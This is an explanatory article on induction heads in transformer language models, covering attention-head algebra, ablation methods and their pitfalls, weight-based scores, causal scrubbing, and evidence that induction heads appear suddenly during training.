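# Induction heads in transformers and label-free methods for locating circuits

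## Attention heads, circuits and what counts as a label

Induction heads are small parts of transformer language models, the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They let a model continue a sequence that appeared earlier in the same text. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic described them in 2021, and they have become a standard test case for mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out what a trained network computes.

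The effect of induction heads is easiest to see with an unusual name. The first paragraph of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* repeats the name Dursley, which a language model receives in several pieces. The first time the name appears, its opening piece does little to help the model predict the rest, but the second time, the full name is already in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) traces how particular components of a small model pick up the earlier occurrence and make the right continuation more probable. The model's weights don't change, so the better prediction must come from the text. Researchers call this in-context learning.

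That small model had only two layers, so researchers could inspect it head by head. Larger models have hundreds or thousands of heads, and most methods for searching them rely on a person who already knows the behaviour and writes test prompts for it. Newer methods try to work without that help, but they differ in how much of it they still use. They also differ in whether they find the same components in a model retrained from another seed (the random number that sets its starting weights and data order) or in a model of another size or family.

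### From tokens to attention heads

A transformer receives text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The models of Elhage and colleagues have a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position, a transformer produces a number called a logit for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities for the next token. Training adjusts the weights to lower the loss, $-\log p(\text{actual next token})$, averaged over many positions.

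Between input and output runs the residual stream, a vector at each position that every layer reads from and adds to. It starts as a learned vector for the token. Each layer then adds the output of its attention heads and the output of an MLP block, a small network that processes each position separately. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the stream after layer $\ell$ as a plain sum:

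$$x^{(\ell)} = x^{(0)} + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Because every contribution is an addition, a researcher can ask what one component added and what the model would do without it.

Attention heads are the components that carry information from one position to another. A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives a query $q_i = W_Q x_i$, a key $k_i = W_K x_i$ and a value $v_i = W_V x_i$. It compares the query at the current position $i$ with the keys at position $i$ and all earlier positions $j$:

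$$A_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right)$$

Here $d_{\text{head}}$ is the length of the query and key vectors, often 64 or 128. The softmax makes the weights positive and makes them add up to one, and it exaggerates differences: scores of 4, 1 and 1 become weights of about 0.91, 0.045 and 0.045. The head then mixes the values in those proportions and adds the result to the stream at position $i$:

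$$h_i = W_O \sum_j A_{ij}\, W_V\, x_j$$

The four matrices act only in pairs. Ignoring scaling, the attention score is $x_i^\top W_Q^\top W_K\, x_j$, so the product $W_{QK} = W_Q^\top W_K$ determines where the head attends. The product $W_{OV} = W_O W_V$ determines what the head writes when it attends there. Elhage and colleagues call these the QK circuit and the OV circuit. They justify the split with a thought experiment in which an attention-only model runs once to record all its attention patterns, then again with those patterns frozen. In the second run, the logits are a linear function of the tokens, and only the OV circuit is left to explain.

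An attention pattern shows only the QK half of a head, not the OV half, which matters for several discovery methods. A head can attend to the right place and still produce no useful output. Completing "Dursley" needs both halves, plus a head in an earlier layer that marks each position with the token before it.

### Circuits, and how to test whether a component matters

A circuit is a small set of connected components that carries out a particular behaviour. Barez and colleagues describe it as a subgraph of the model's computation, where the nodes are components such as heads and MLP blocks and the edges are the flow of information between them. Researchers who look for whole capabilities define each capability by a set of prompts that exercise it, and they count a circuit as a success if it recovers the model's performance on those prompts.

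The usual test is ablation, removing a component's output and measuring the effect on the model's behavior. As *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) points out, a transformer has no null value for a component's output, so the experimenter has to put something in its place. Zero ablation uses a vector of zeros, mean ablation uses the component's average output over some set of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different text.

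Zero ablation and mean ablation can give different answers because a head's output has a constant part and a part that varies with the input. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains that zero ablation removes both parts, while mean ablation removes only the variation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the extreme example of a head that adds 100 to the residual stream whatever the text. Later layers depend on that constant, so zeroing the head could break the model even though the head passes on no information about the input.

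Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, divide the damage from ablating a component into deletion, the loss of information the component carried, and spoofing, in which the replacement value gives later layers misleading information. To reduce spoofing, they search for the constant replacement that does the least damage. They tested this on GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 144 attention heads, using prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the answer is "John". For the median component, the best constant did 11 percent of the damage that zeros did, 18 percent of the damage from resampling and 33 percent of the damage from the mean. If, as they argue, the excess is all spoofing, nearly nine-tenths of the damage from zero ablation of a typical component is an artefact of the zeros.

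The choice of ablation method can also change which head appears to matter. A hobbyist working with Gemma-2-2B, a two-billion-parameter model from Google, looked for the head behind an internal signal that responds to the second occurrence of a recent word. The signal came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits a model's activations into many features, only a few of them active at once. The hobbyist tested 2,000 sequences in which a pair of tokens A B appears and A then returns. Under zero ablation, head 3 in layer 12 looked like the source, because removing it cut the signal by 57 percent, while removing head 6 cut it by 12 percent. Under mean ablation, head 3 no longer looked like the source, because removing it raised the signal by 7 percent, while removing head 6 raised it by 1 percent.

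Mean ablation was not necessarily more accurate than zero ablation here, because the mean was computed from the same 2,000 sequences, all of which contain a repetition. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, explain that mean and resample ablation remove only information that varies across the chosen texts. If head 3 produces much the same output whenever a token recurs, mean ablation would preserve that output and make the head look inactive even though it was contributing. Resampling from texts without a repetition might show which result is right, but the experiment did not include this test and covered only one layer of one model.

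Other experiments show no such reversal. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026), removing the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B most important for school mathematics problems lowered performance by 41 percent with zeros and 36 percent with means. The choice of replacement seems to matter more when researchers keep the circuit and replace everything else. In *Through the Looking Glass*, the results for the three replacements were within seven points of each other when the circuit was removed. When only the circuit remained, the model's prediction survived in 33 percent of cases with zeros and 3 percent with resampling. An ablation result is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the replacement value and the texts used to compute it. Published work has no standard method, and when Miller and colleagues compared seven circuit studies, they found that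 no two made all the same choices.

Ablation also needs a control, because removing any small set of heads may impair the model. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) uses a matched-random control, which ablates an equal number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers, excluding the heads under test. Matching by layer matters because layers differ in how much they contribute to the final logits.

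Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, tested GPT-2 small on completing a repeated list of four words. Huang picked the five heads whose removal hurt performance most on half of the prompts, then tested them on the other half. Removing one of these heads lowered the log-probability of the right word by 0.412 on average, which reduces the probability itself by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for sets of five random heads and 0.051 for sets matched by layer. None of 1,000 random draws had as large an effect as the chosen five.

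To find out what the five heads matter for, Huang compared their effect on copying with their effect on an arithmetic task that the model cannot do at all. The difference was larger than for random heads, but not convincingly (p = 0.078), and it weakened in a larger rerun (p = 0.274). Four of the five heads are in the first two layers, where damage may spread to many tasks. Huang therefore does not claim that the five heads carry out induction. A matched-random control rules out the possibility that any heads in those layers would have had the same effect, but it does not establish what the chosen heads compute.

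Huang also found a bug in existing code for zeroing a single head, which no control would fix. The code applied the zeroing after $W_O$ had mixed the heads, so it removed a slice of the mixture instead of that head's output. The five most important heads under the faulty code were all different from the five under the corrected code.

Ablation can understate a head's importance too. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes backup heads, which contribute little until another head fails and then take over part of its function. It cites a measurement in which the backup compensated for about 70 percent of what was lost.

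### Kinds of supervision

Researchers often call a method label-free or unsupervised when it avoids one kind of human help but still relies on another. The A B … A pattern can illustrate all the forms this help takes.

| Supervision | What a person supplies | Example for induction |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | The token the model should predict | B, after A B … A |
| Counterfactual prompt | An altered prompt with a different correct answer | A C … A, where the answer is C |
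| Data set chosen to show one behaviour | Texts that all call for the behaviour | Random sequences, each with a repeated pair |
| Named attention pattern | The position to which a head should attend | The token after the earlier A |
| Names given only after discovery | An interpretation of components already found | Calling a group of heads "induction" because they respond to repeated text |
| Next-token loss on ordinary text | Nothing beyond the text | Average loss over web pages |

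A counterfactual prompt is the hardest item to build, but it makes the comparison more precise. Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in", so that only the landmark changes while the language and sentence form stay fixed. The comparison therefore finds only components sensitive to that change. It would miss a component that represents "the answer is a place", because that component would behave identically on both prompts.

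Methods that don't use counterfactual prompt pairs can still need other kinds of supervision. In *Beyond Patching*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) find circuits without counterfactual prompts and describe their method as using strictly less supervision than the standard ones. It still needs a loss for each task, which depends on the correct answer, and a set of task prompts with several paraphrases of each.

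Finding heads by a named attention pattern requires no correct answers, but someone must have described the pattern beforehand, and it can be defined in more than one way. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) scores a head for induction by its attention to the earlier occurrence of the current token. Scoring by attention to the token after that occurrence, which is the canonical position, gives the same classification for 86.9 percent of heads, so the choice of definition changes the classification of about one head in eight.

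Names given after discovery are a much weaker form of supervision because they cannot steer the search. *Structural Inference* (2025) measured how the components of a small language model respond to changes in the data, looked for the main directions of variation in those responses, and only then checked which known token patterns the directions matched. The induction circuit was among the results. Human judgement still plays a part, because people tend to recognise patterns they already have names for.

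Ordinary next-token loss belongs at the bottom of the table because each text supplies its own answers, so nobody has to label anything, and an average over varied text singles out no behaviour in advance. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) scores ablations by the change in loss across a data set. But the loss moves up the table once someone chooses where to apply it. On a sequence A B … A, the loss at the last position is $-\log p(B)$, so choosing that position amounts to labelling B as the correct answer.

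The same caution applies to measurements that use no loss. Xu ranks heads by how varied their outputs are, a measure that uses neither answers nor gradients. But in most of the models he measures those outputs at the final A of each of 2,000 synthetic induction sequences. Although the formula is label-free, the choice of data set and position already contains information about induction.

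## The induction circuit in a two-layer transformer

Elhage and colleagues traced the completion of "Dursley" to pairs of heads in a model with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. Leaving out the MLP blocks let them write the model's output as a sum of paths from the input tokens to the logits and examine each path separately. They found that several second-layer heads, the induction heads, depend on a first-layer previous-token head, which attends mainly to the previous token.

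### From A B C A to B

Suppose the text is a start marker followed by A B C A, so that the model should now predict B.

In the first layer, the previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. Its OV circuit copies the previous token into a part of the residual stream that the current token's own vector doesn't use. At B's position, the stream then encodes both that the current token is B and that the previous token was A.

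In the second layer, the induction head computes a query from the final A and a key from every position. Its keys come mainly from the record of the preceding token, so the query for A matches the key at B's position. This is an example of K-composition, in which an earlier head's output changes the keys that a later head matches against.

The algebra is short if the previous-token head attends only to the previous token and the other first-layer heads contribute nothing. Let $e_j$ be the starting vector of the token at position $j$. After the first layer, the stream at that position is $x_j = e_j + W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} e_{j-1}$. Ignoring the same record on the query side, the induction head's score for attending from position $i$ to position $j$ is

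$$e_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j = e_i^\top W_{QK}\, e_j + e_i^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, e_{j-1}$$

The term with $e_j$ compares the current token with the token at position $j$, and the term with $e_{j-1}$ compares it with the token at position $j-1$. In an induction head, the $e_{j-1}$ term dominates. It is large when the current token is the same as the token at position $j-1$.

Suppose, for example, that a matching record gives a score of 6, the start marker always has a score of 3, and the three other positions each have a score of 0. The softmax raises $e$ to each score and divides each result by their total, which is 403.4 + 20.1 + 3 = 426.5.

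| Position | Token | Record of the token before | Score from the final A | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start marker | none | 3 | 0.047 |
| 1 | A | start marker | 0 | 0.002 |
| 2 | B | A | 6 | 0.946 |
| 3 | C | B | 0 | 0.002 |
| 4 | A | C | 0 | 0.002 |

The OV circuit then turns attention into a prediction. If full attention to a token raises that token's logit by 4, an attention weight of 0.946 raises B's logit by about 3.8. This multiplies the odds of B by about 44, which would raise a probability of 1 percent to about 31 percent.

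When there is nothing to copy, the head attends mostly to the start marker. In this example, no earlier record matches at C's position, so the marker receives 87 percent of the attention. Elhage and colleagues observed the same pattern in their model. Positions that receive attention by default in this way have small value vectors, so the head adds little to the residual stream.

These steps don't depend on which tokens A and B are. To check this, Elhage and colleagues gave the model a sequence of random tokens three times in a row. Statistics about which words usually go together could not help here, but the induction heads still attended to the right positions.

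An induction head can also be built with Q-composition instead of K-composition, meaning that the earlier head changes the induction head's query instead of its keys. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reports evidence of this mechanism in GPT-2, which adds information about position to the residual stream. An earlier head attends from the final A to the first A and copies back its position. The induction head uses that position in its query, shifts it forward by one and attends to B. The models of Elhage and colleagues keep position out of the residual stream, so they cannot use this mechanism.

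### Why one layer is not enough

An attention score in the first layer depends on the two tokens being compared and their positions. To attend to B because A came before it, a head needs information about A at B's position. Before any attention, the residual stream there contains only B, so an earlier head has to put that information there, as Olsson and colleagues point out.

A one-layer model can copy earlier tokens in a cruder way. Elhage and colleagues describe its heads as tables of "skip-trigrams", in which an earlier token and the current token together raise the probability of a third. For example, if "keep" appeared earlier and the current token is "in", a head may raise the probability of "mind". In many of these entries, the head attends to an earlier token that often follows the current one and raises the probability of that same token. This works only for pairs that were common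 in training, whereas an induction head can use a pair that occurs for the first time in the prompt.

The tables also produce errors, because the QK and OV circuits store their halves separately. A head that makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely. The QK circuit determines how much the current "in" or "at" attends to "keep", but the OV circuit then promotes the same continuations in both cases.

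*Out-of-distribution generalization via composition* (Song, Xu and Zhong, 2024) compared one-layer and two-layer attention-only models on copying. Each 64-token sequence contained a random segment of 10 to 19 tokens that appeared twice. The two-layer model learned to copy and could still do so when the segment grew to 25 tokens and the tokens came from a different distribution. The one-layer model learned only which tokens were common.

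*One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task* (2024) proves that a one-layer transformer must be exponentially larger than a two-layer transformer that can solve the task, so the failure to find a one-layer solution may not be due to training alone. According to *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025), a collection of hand-built transformers, the one-layer transformer's size must grow at least roughly in proportion to the length of the sequence.

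The proof bounds how much information can reach the last position. In one layer, each head delivers a weighted average of vectors that each depend on a single token and its position. Information about which token followed which must therefore pass through a limited number of averages, and a long enough sequence contains more of it than they can carry. A large enough one-layer model avoids this limit, but it would need a different method that takes far more resources than the two-step circuit.

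Chained versions of the task are harder still. In a two-hop task, the model must find the token that followed the earlier A, say B, and then the token that followed an earlier B. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) proves that one attention-only layer with $k$ heads cannot solve the task with $k+1$ hops. The result does not apply to ordinary induction, which has one hop.

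### Scoring a head by its behaviour

Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behavior on repeated random tokens, because the weights of large models with MLP blocks are much harder to interpret. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching) and raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying).

The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to the positions an induction head should attend to, averaged again over ten sequences. Each sequence is a start marker followed by 25 random tokens repeated four times, with the most and least common tokens excluded from the draw. Part of the paper's appendix describes the target as the token before the earlier copy, but the definition, corrected in September 2022, makes clear that the target is the token after it.

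A shorter sequence shows the calculation. Take a start marker followed by A B C A B C. From the second A, the head should attend to the first B, and from the second B to the first C. From the second C it should attend to the second A, because that is what followed the first C. If the head gives these targets 0.90, 0.80 and 0.70 of its attention, its score is

$$\frac{0.90 + 0.80 + 0.70}{3} = 0.80$$

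A head that spread its attention evenly over all visible positions would score $(1/5 + 1/6 + 1/7)/3 \approx 0.17$. In the full test, which has 101 positions, such a head would score below 0.04, so a high score is very unlikely to be an accident.

The prefix-matching score covers only the QK half of a head. The copying score converts a head's output into logits and measures how much of the total increase goes to the attended token, on a scale from −1 to 1. In their models with more than 16 layers, Olsson and colleagues found a few heads that matched prefixes well but had negative copying scores.

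In terms of supervision, the prefix-matching score relies on a named attention pattern and on a data set built to bring that pattern out.

### Reading the circuit from the weights

The same two properties can be seen in the weights. For copying, the relevant matrix is $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$, where $W_E$ turns tokens into vectors and $W_U$ turns vectors into logits. Each entry of $M$ is how much attending to a given token changes the logit of a given output token.

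A positive eigenvalue of $M$ corresponds to a combination of tokens that raises its own logits. Elhage and colleagues therefore summarise copying by the eigenvalues $\lambda_i$:

$$\frac{\sum_i \lambda_i}{\sum_i |\lambda_i|}$$

Eigenvalues of 3, 2, 1 and −1 give 5/7, or about 0.71. A matrix with only positive eigenvalues gives 1, and a random matrix gives a value near 0 because its positive and negative eigenvalues tend to cancel. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, $M$ has 2.5 billion entries, but its non-zero eigenvalues are the same as those of a 64-by-64 matrix, so the measure takes little compute.

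The measure can mislead. Consider a vocabulary of two tokens and the matrix

$$M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -3 \\ 2 & 4 \end{pmatrix}$$

Its eigenvalues are 1 and 2, so the copying measure is a perfect 1, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the other's by 2. Elhage and colleagues acknowledge such cases and treat positive eigenvalues as strong evidence of copying on average, not as proof. Copying is also not specific to induction heads. In their one-layer model, which has no induction heads, 10 of the 12 heads copied by this measure.

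Prefix matching has its own matrix, which comes from the K-composition term:

$$W = W_E^\top W_{QK} W_{OV}^{\text{prev}} W_E$$

The diagonal entries of $W$ show how strongly each token matches a record of itself. Their sum is the trace, which also equals the sum of the eigenvalues. Olsson and colleagues compute $W$ for every earlier head, weight each matrix by how much that head attends to the previous token, and take the trace of their sum. A large positive trace means that tokens tend to match their own earlier occurrences. The measure still depends partly on text, because the weights come from attention patterns on an example passage.

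Song and colleagues used a related test that needs no input text. They multiplied the second layer's $W_{QK}$ by the first layer's $W_{OV}$ and checked whether the diagonal of the product stood out from the other entries. If it does, the second layer undoes the first layer's change of subspace and compares vectors in the same subspace. In their model, the diagonal emerged at the same point in training as the ability to copy unfamiliar sequences.

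The composition score asks a broader question, namely how much a later head reads from an earlier one:

$$\frac{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}{\lVert W_{QK}^{\text{later}} \rVert_F \, \lVert W_{OV}^{\text{earlier}} \rVert_F}$$

The Frobenius norm $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. Elhage and colleagues subtract from the composition score the value expected for random matrices of the same shape. Unlike the trace, the score has no sign, so it can show that two heads are connected but not that the later one matches identical tokens. They checked the sign separately and found that all the induction heads had strongly positive eigenvalues in both the matching and the copying matrix. Selecting heads for high composition scores did not guarantee this, so the result is evidence for the proposed algorithm.

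Olsson and colleagues report in an appendix that, in small attention-only models, two measures computed from the weights agree with behaviour. The copying measure "correlates well" with the behavioural copying score, and the QK trace with the prefix-matching score. They show this in scatter plots and do not extend the comparison to models with MLP blocks. The agreement therefore supports the measures in attention-only models, for which researchers derived the algebra, but does not show how accurate they are in ordinary language models.

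These measures need no task prompts or correct answers. But a researcher must already know the circuit to choose which matrices to multiply, so the measures are better for confirming a known mechanism than for finding an unknown one.

### Corrections to the picture of one head feeding another

Chris Olah, a co-author of the paper, later reported that the original diagram of composition scores was wrong because a bug had caused matrices to be multiplied in the wrong order. Reordering leaves eigenvalues unchanged but can change the Frobenius norm, and the faulty scores happened to reflect mainly induction. The corrected diagram still shows the link from the previous-token head, but it also shows other connections. Two of the induction heads rely on another first-layer head, which attends to the last several tokens.

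A composition score can miss a connection even when it is computed correctly. Yamagiwa, Takase and Shimodaira (2026), in *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel*, argue that the score gives too much weight to the strongest directions in each matrix. Suppose an earlier head writes along two directions with strengths 10 and 1. A later head that reads only the strong direction gets a score of 0.995, while one that reads only the weak direction gets 0.0995, although each shares exactly one direction with the earlier head.

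Their alternative, the projection kernel, ignores strength. It compares the subspace one head writes to with the subspace the other reads from by summing the squared cosines of the angles between them. Two subspaces that share ten directions and are otherwise perpendicular get a value of 10.

In a two-layer attention-only model, the kernel was large for exactly two pairs of heads, each linking a previous-token head to the strongest induction head. The composition score was large for only one of those pairs and was higher for many unrelated pairs. In GPT-2 small, the two measures of K-composition had a rank correlation of 0.844 over all pairs of heads, but −0.110 among pairs in the top 3 percent by either measure.

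Part of that drop is a selection effect, since keeping only pairs that score high on at least one measure weakens any correlation. The difference still matters in practice, because researchers usually look at the top of the list, and the two lists differ there. Because the kernel ignores strength, it can count a direction along which a head writes almost nothing. It is also not specific to induction, as two heads in GPT-2 small had high values with many later heads.

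In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) question whether a whole head is the right unit of analysis. They split the weight matrices of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into simple pieces, trained so that each input needs only a few. A piece can span several heads.

In this model, the head with the clearest previous-token pattern gave only about 60 percent of its attention to the previous token. Other heads in the same layer also attended to it. One piece of the query matrix and one piece of the key matrix produced much of this behaviour across the layer. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query piece, attention to recent tokens fell sharply in every head that had attended to them strongly. Removing any other query piece had no distinguishable effect.

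The heads also seemed to copy different information from the previous position, though the evidence for this was weak. Ablating the main previous-token head in such a model would remove only part of the previous-token behaviour and would also disrupt whatever else the head does. The QK trace partly accounts for this because it includes all earlier heads, weighted by their attention to the previous token, instead of just one.

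### How much the simple account explains

Scores and weights can identify the right heads without showing that the account of how they work is complete. One way to test the account is to replace a head's actual attention with the attention it predicts. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, did this in two-layer models and measured how much of the damage from ablating a head was repaired by the predicted attention. He described the results in a comment on Olsson and colleagues' paper.

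Exact attention to the previous token repaired 99 percent for the previous-token head. For the induction head, a rule that attended to exact A B … A matches and to the first token repaired about 65 percent. Letting the rule also match two tokens in a row, as in A B C … A B, repaired another 10 percent.

A stricter test, called causal scrubbing, examines the inputs to each part of the head. The experimenter states which inputs matter and replaces all the others with activations from an unrelated text (resample ablation). If the experimenter is right, the model should perform as well as before.

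Researchers applied the test to a two-layer attention-only model with eight heads per layer. Two of its heads are induction heads. They measured the loss on web text, but only after tokens for which induction tends to help. The loss there was normally 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when the induction heads received an unrelated text. The researchers scored each version of the account by the percentage of this 0.053 difference it recovered.

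The simple account claims that an induction head's query comes only from the current token, its key only from the previous-token head, and its value only from the token at the attended position. These claims recovered 51, 79 and 90 percent of the effect when tested separately, but only 35 percent when tested together. Some of the people behind the original account had guessed roughly the combined figure when the researchers described the experiment to them, so they had never thought the simple version was complete.

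The researchers then added what was missing in stages.

| Account of the induction heads | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the average effect of all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Lets queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
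| Adds exceptions in the previous-token head | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The first addition accounts for the way many first-layer heads attend partly to the current token and so predictably change its vector. The induction heads have adapted to the changed vector, so the bare token alone is no longer the right input. Using the last three tokens helps because a longer match, such as X A B … X A, is better evidence that B comes next than a match on A alone.

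The largest remaining gap was in the query. Three first-layer heads attend to every earlier copy of the current token. In the first layer, every copy has the same value vector, so doing so gives almost the same result as attending only to the current token. When the researchers treated these heads as attending only to the current token, the share recovered by the query rose from 87 to 97 percent.

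The last addition covers cases where the previous-token head does not attend to the previous token. After "a", for instance, it tends to attend two positions back, and it also behaves differently around certain quotation marks and full stops.

The refined account recovers 89 percent of the induction heads' effect, and K-composition with the previous-token head is still central to it. That figure is for tokens chosen because induction helps with them, and the account recovers less when the loss is measured on all tokens. Leaving the previous-token head and the three copy-attending heads intact recovers 91 percent on the chosen tokens, so simplifying those heads lowers the recovered effect by only about two percentage points. Most of what the refined account still misses must come from elsewhere, for example from information more than three tokens back.

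## The sudden appearance of induction heads in 34 language models

The detailed account of the induction circuit comes from models with two attention layers and no MLP blocks. To find out whether the same kind of head matters in ordinary language models, Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training and ablated attention heads more than 50,000 times. They argued that induction heads might produce most of the in-context learning in large models, but called their evidence preliminary and indirect.

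Most of the 34 models had one to six layers, with or without MLP blocks. Six larger ones ranged from 13 million to 13 billion parameters. Each model had a single training run, and models that shared a data set received its texts in the same order. The study can therefore show agreement across model sizes and designs, but not across random seeds.

### A jump early in training

To measure in-context learning without choosing a task, Olsson and colleagues compared the loss late in a text with the loss near its start. Their in-context learning score is the loss on the 500th token minus the loss on the 50th, averaged over many texts. A model that makes good use of the text has a lower loss at token 500, so its score is negative. Later papers swap the two terms, so that a larger number means more improvement:

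$$\Delta = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

If the average loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500, then $\Delta$ is 0.4 nats (the unit of loss when using natural logarithms). On a geometric average, the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at token 500 as at token 50. The score requires only next-token loss on ordinary text, the weakest form of supervision.

In models with more than one layer, $\Delta$ rose abruptly from under 0.15 nats to about 0.4 and stayed there for the rest of training. The rise came between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens in the larger models, and between about 1 and 3 billion in the small ones. In the same window, the prefix-matching scores of some heads rose sharply and the loss curve had a visible bump. None of these changes occurred in one-layer models.

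On the opening of *Harry Potter*, models improved over the window mainly at predicting repeated sequences, such as the last token of a later "The Dursleys". They got worse at predicting "Potter" in "Mrs Potter". "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs", so the models now predicted it again, which is the kind of error copying would produce.

$\Delta$ ended up about the same in a two-layer model and in one with 13 billion parameters. The larger model predicts every token better, but it gains most of its advantage within the first ten tokens, and $\Delta$ measures only what a model gains between the 50th token and the 500th.

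### Six arguments of unequal strength

Olsson and colleagues give six arguments and rate each one separately for three groups of models. These are their ratings for the strong claim, that induction heads account for most in-context learning:

| Argument | Small, attention only | Small, with MLP blocks | Large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads appear at the same time as the jump in $\Delta$ | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational | Medium, correlational |
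| A change of architecture shifts both together | Medium, interventional | Medium, interventional | Weak, interventional |
| Ablating induction heads lowers $\Delta$ | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Not tested |
| Some induction heads also match abstract patterns | No rating | No rating | Plausibility only |
| The known mechanism should improve later predictions | Weak, mechanistic | No rating | No rating |
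| Small and large models develop alike | No rating | No rating | Analogy only |

The simultaneous appearance is striking because it recurs in so many models, but a common cause could explain it. A model may be learning to combine layers in general at that point in training, which would make induction heads possible along with other mechanisms. The evidence is also coarser for the larger models because each had only about 15 snapshots.

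To get beyond correlation, they changed the architecture so that a single layer could perform induction. Their "smeared key" design puts information about A directly into the key at B's position, by mixing each key with the one before it:

$$k_j \leftarrow \sigma(\alpha)\, k_j + \big(1-\sigma(\alpha)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Each head learns its own number $\alpha$, which the function $\sigma$ converts to a value between 0 and 1. If $\sigma(\alpha)$ is 0.2, the key at B's position is 20 percent B's own key and 80 percent A's. A query for A then matches that key without any previous-token head.

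If induction causes the jump, one-layer models with smeared keys should show it, and deeper ones should show it sooner than ordinary models of the same depth. The one-layer model did go through a jump, which ordinary one-layer models never do, and the two-layer model went through it earlier than its ordinary counterpart. The experiment shows that easy access to the previous token is enough for the ability to form. It is weaker evidence about large models, partly because the researchers built smeared-key models with only one and two layers. Smeared keys could also help any other computation that depends on pairs of neighbouring tokens.

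Ablation gives the most direct evidence. In small attention-only models, almost all of $\Delta$ appears to come from induction heads. In small models with MLP blocks, the results are only suggestive, because the MLP blocks process the heads' outputs and the heads' contributions no longer simply add up. The compute needed to test every head grows faster than the model itself, and Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the full-scale models, which their main hypothesis is about.

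Removing most of the other heads in the small attention-only models raised $\Delta$. The researchers attribute this to tokens that can be predicted from either general knowledge of language or the earlier text. When an ablation damages the general knowledge, the earlier text can improve predictions more, so $\Delta$ can rise while the model gets worse.

The remaining arguments about large models extrapolate from small ones. A head that looks up what followed a token last time should become more useful as the text grows, because there are more earlier cases to find. The training curves of large models also resemble those of small ones. But a larger model has more heads, so it has more room for other mechanisms that combine layers. Olsson and colleagues regard this as the most compelling alternative, since such mechanisms could form in the same period of training and together matter more than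 induction.

The claim that larger models contain induction heads is less controversial. Tom Lieberum, a master's student at the University of Amsterdam, applied the behavioural definition to the public models GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. In a comment published with the paper, he reported candidates mostly from the middle layers onwards.

### Matching similar tokens

Induction heads could account for most in-context learning only if they do something more general than literal copying. Olsson and colleagues propose that in large models they also complete the pattern A\* B\* … A with B, where A\* is similar to A and B\* is similar to B. For example, if A\* and B\* are French words and A and B are their English equivalents, such a head translates word by word.

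The paper describes three heads from its 13-billion-parameter model, all of which also match prefixes on random tokens. One copies text literally, and another helps to translate between English, French and German. The third works on lists with lines such as "June lion: 0" and "purple snake: 2", where the number depends on whether the first word is a month or a colour and whether the second is an animal or a fruit. When the model has to supply the number, this head puts about 65 percent of its attention on earlier lines of the same category.

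The translation head scores 0.85 on prefix matching but only 0.20 on copying, while the literal copier scores 0.89 on copying. The translation head attends like an induction head but does little direct copying, and the researchers guess that later layers process its output further. Three chosen examples show that one head can do both jobs, but they don't show how often this happens.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found that the two jobs are mostly done by different heads. They studied four models with about seven or eight billion parameters each, including Meta's Llama-2-7b. Their method uses words that a model receives as several tokens, such as "waxwing", which is split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They built prompts in which a sequence of random tokens followed by such a word appears twice. Just before the word was due to recur, they recorded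 each head's output and inserted it into a prompt that lacked the first copy.

If the insertion makes the second piece, "ax", more likely, the head is probably carrying the whole word, because "ax" comes one token after the next token. Feucht and colleagues call such heads concept-level induction heads. To find token-level induction heads, they used random tokens instead of words and measured the probability of the next token. The heads that scored highest on one test rarely scored highest on the other. Token-level heads attended to the next token, while concept-level heads attended to the end of the next word.

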